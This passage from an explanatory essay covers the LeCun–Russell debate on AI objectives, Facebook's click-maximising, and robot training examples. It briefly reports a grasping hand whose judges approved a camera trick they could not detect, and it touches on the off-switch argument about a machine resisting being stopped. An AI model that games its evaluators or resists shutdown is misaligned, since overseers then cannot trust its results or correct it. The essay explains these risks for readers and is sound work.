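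They also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he offered as an example of changing objectives when problems appear. Russell said it proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions fit the events, because Facebook did correct its objectives, but only after the harm that concerned Russell.

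Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives and to leave alone anything whose value is unclear, much as the lava-avoiding robot does. LeCun wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge could correct a machine's behaviour without rewriting its code. Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake.

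For narrow robots, LeCun's side of the coffee machine argument is stronger. Spot's walking policy has no information about who is standing near an off switch, so it can't learn to stop that person. Designers corrected the traffic-smoothing policy's early faults in simulation by revising the reward, as LeCun would recommend.

Russell's point about Facebook is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require an intelligent machine. A count of clicks is a simple score, and it caused trouble because it left out effects that were slow and hard to measure. Russell compared this with pollution, which a government can measure and tax, whereas the manipulation of people's preferences is much harder to price. Gearbox wear in robots is also slow, although it eventually becomes noticeable.

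John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that repeated trial and error fails when designers can't see a problem or don't get another chance to fix it. Giving a robot a narrow task makes both situations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The grasping hand had a very narrow task, and its judges still approved of the camera trick because they couldn't detect it.

When the simulated care robot pressed far too hard on a patient's arm, the designers had to discard only one policy, and they could add a limit on force and train again. A real patient would already have been injured, so the limit would have to be in place before anyone had seen the robot press too hard.
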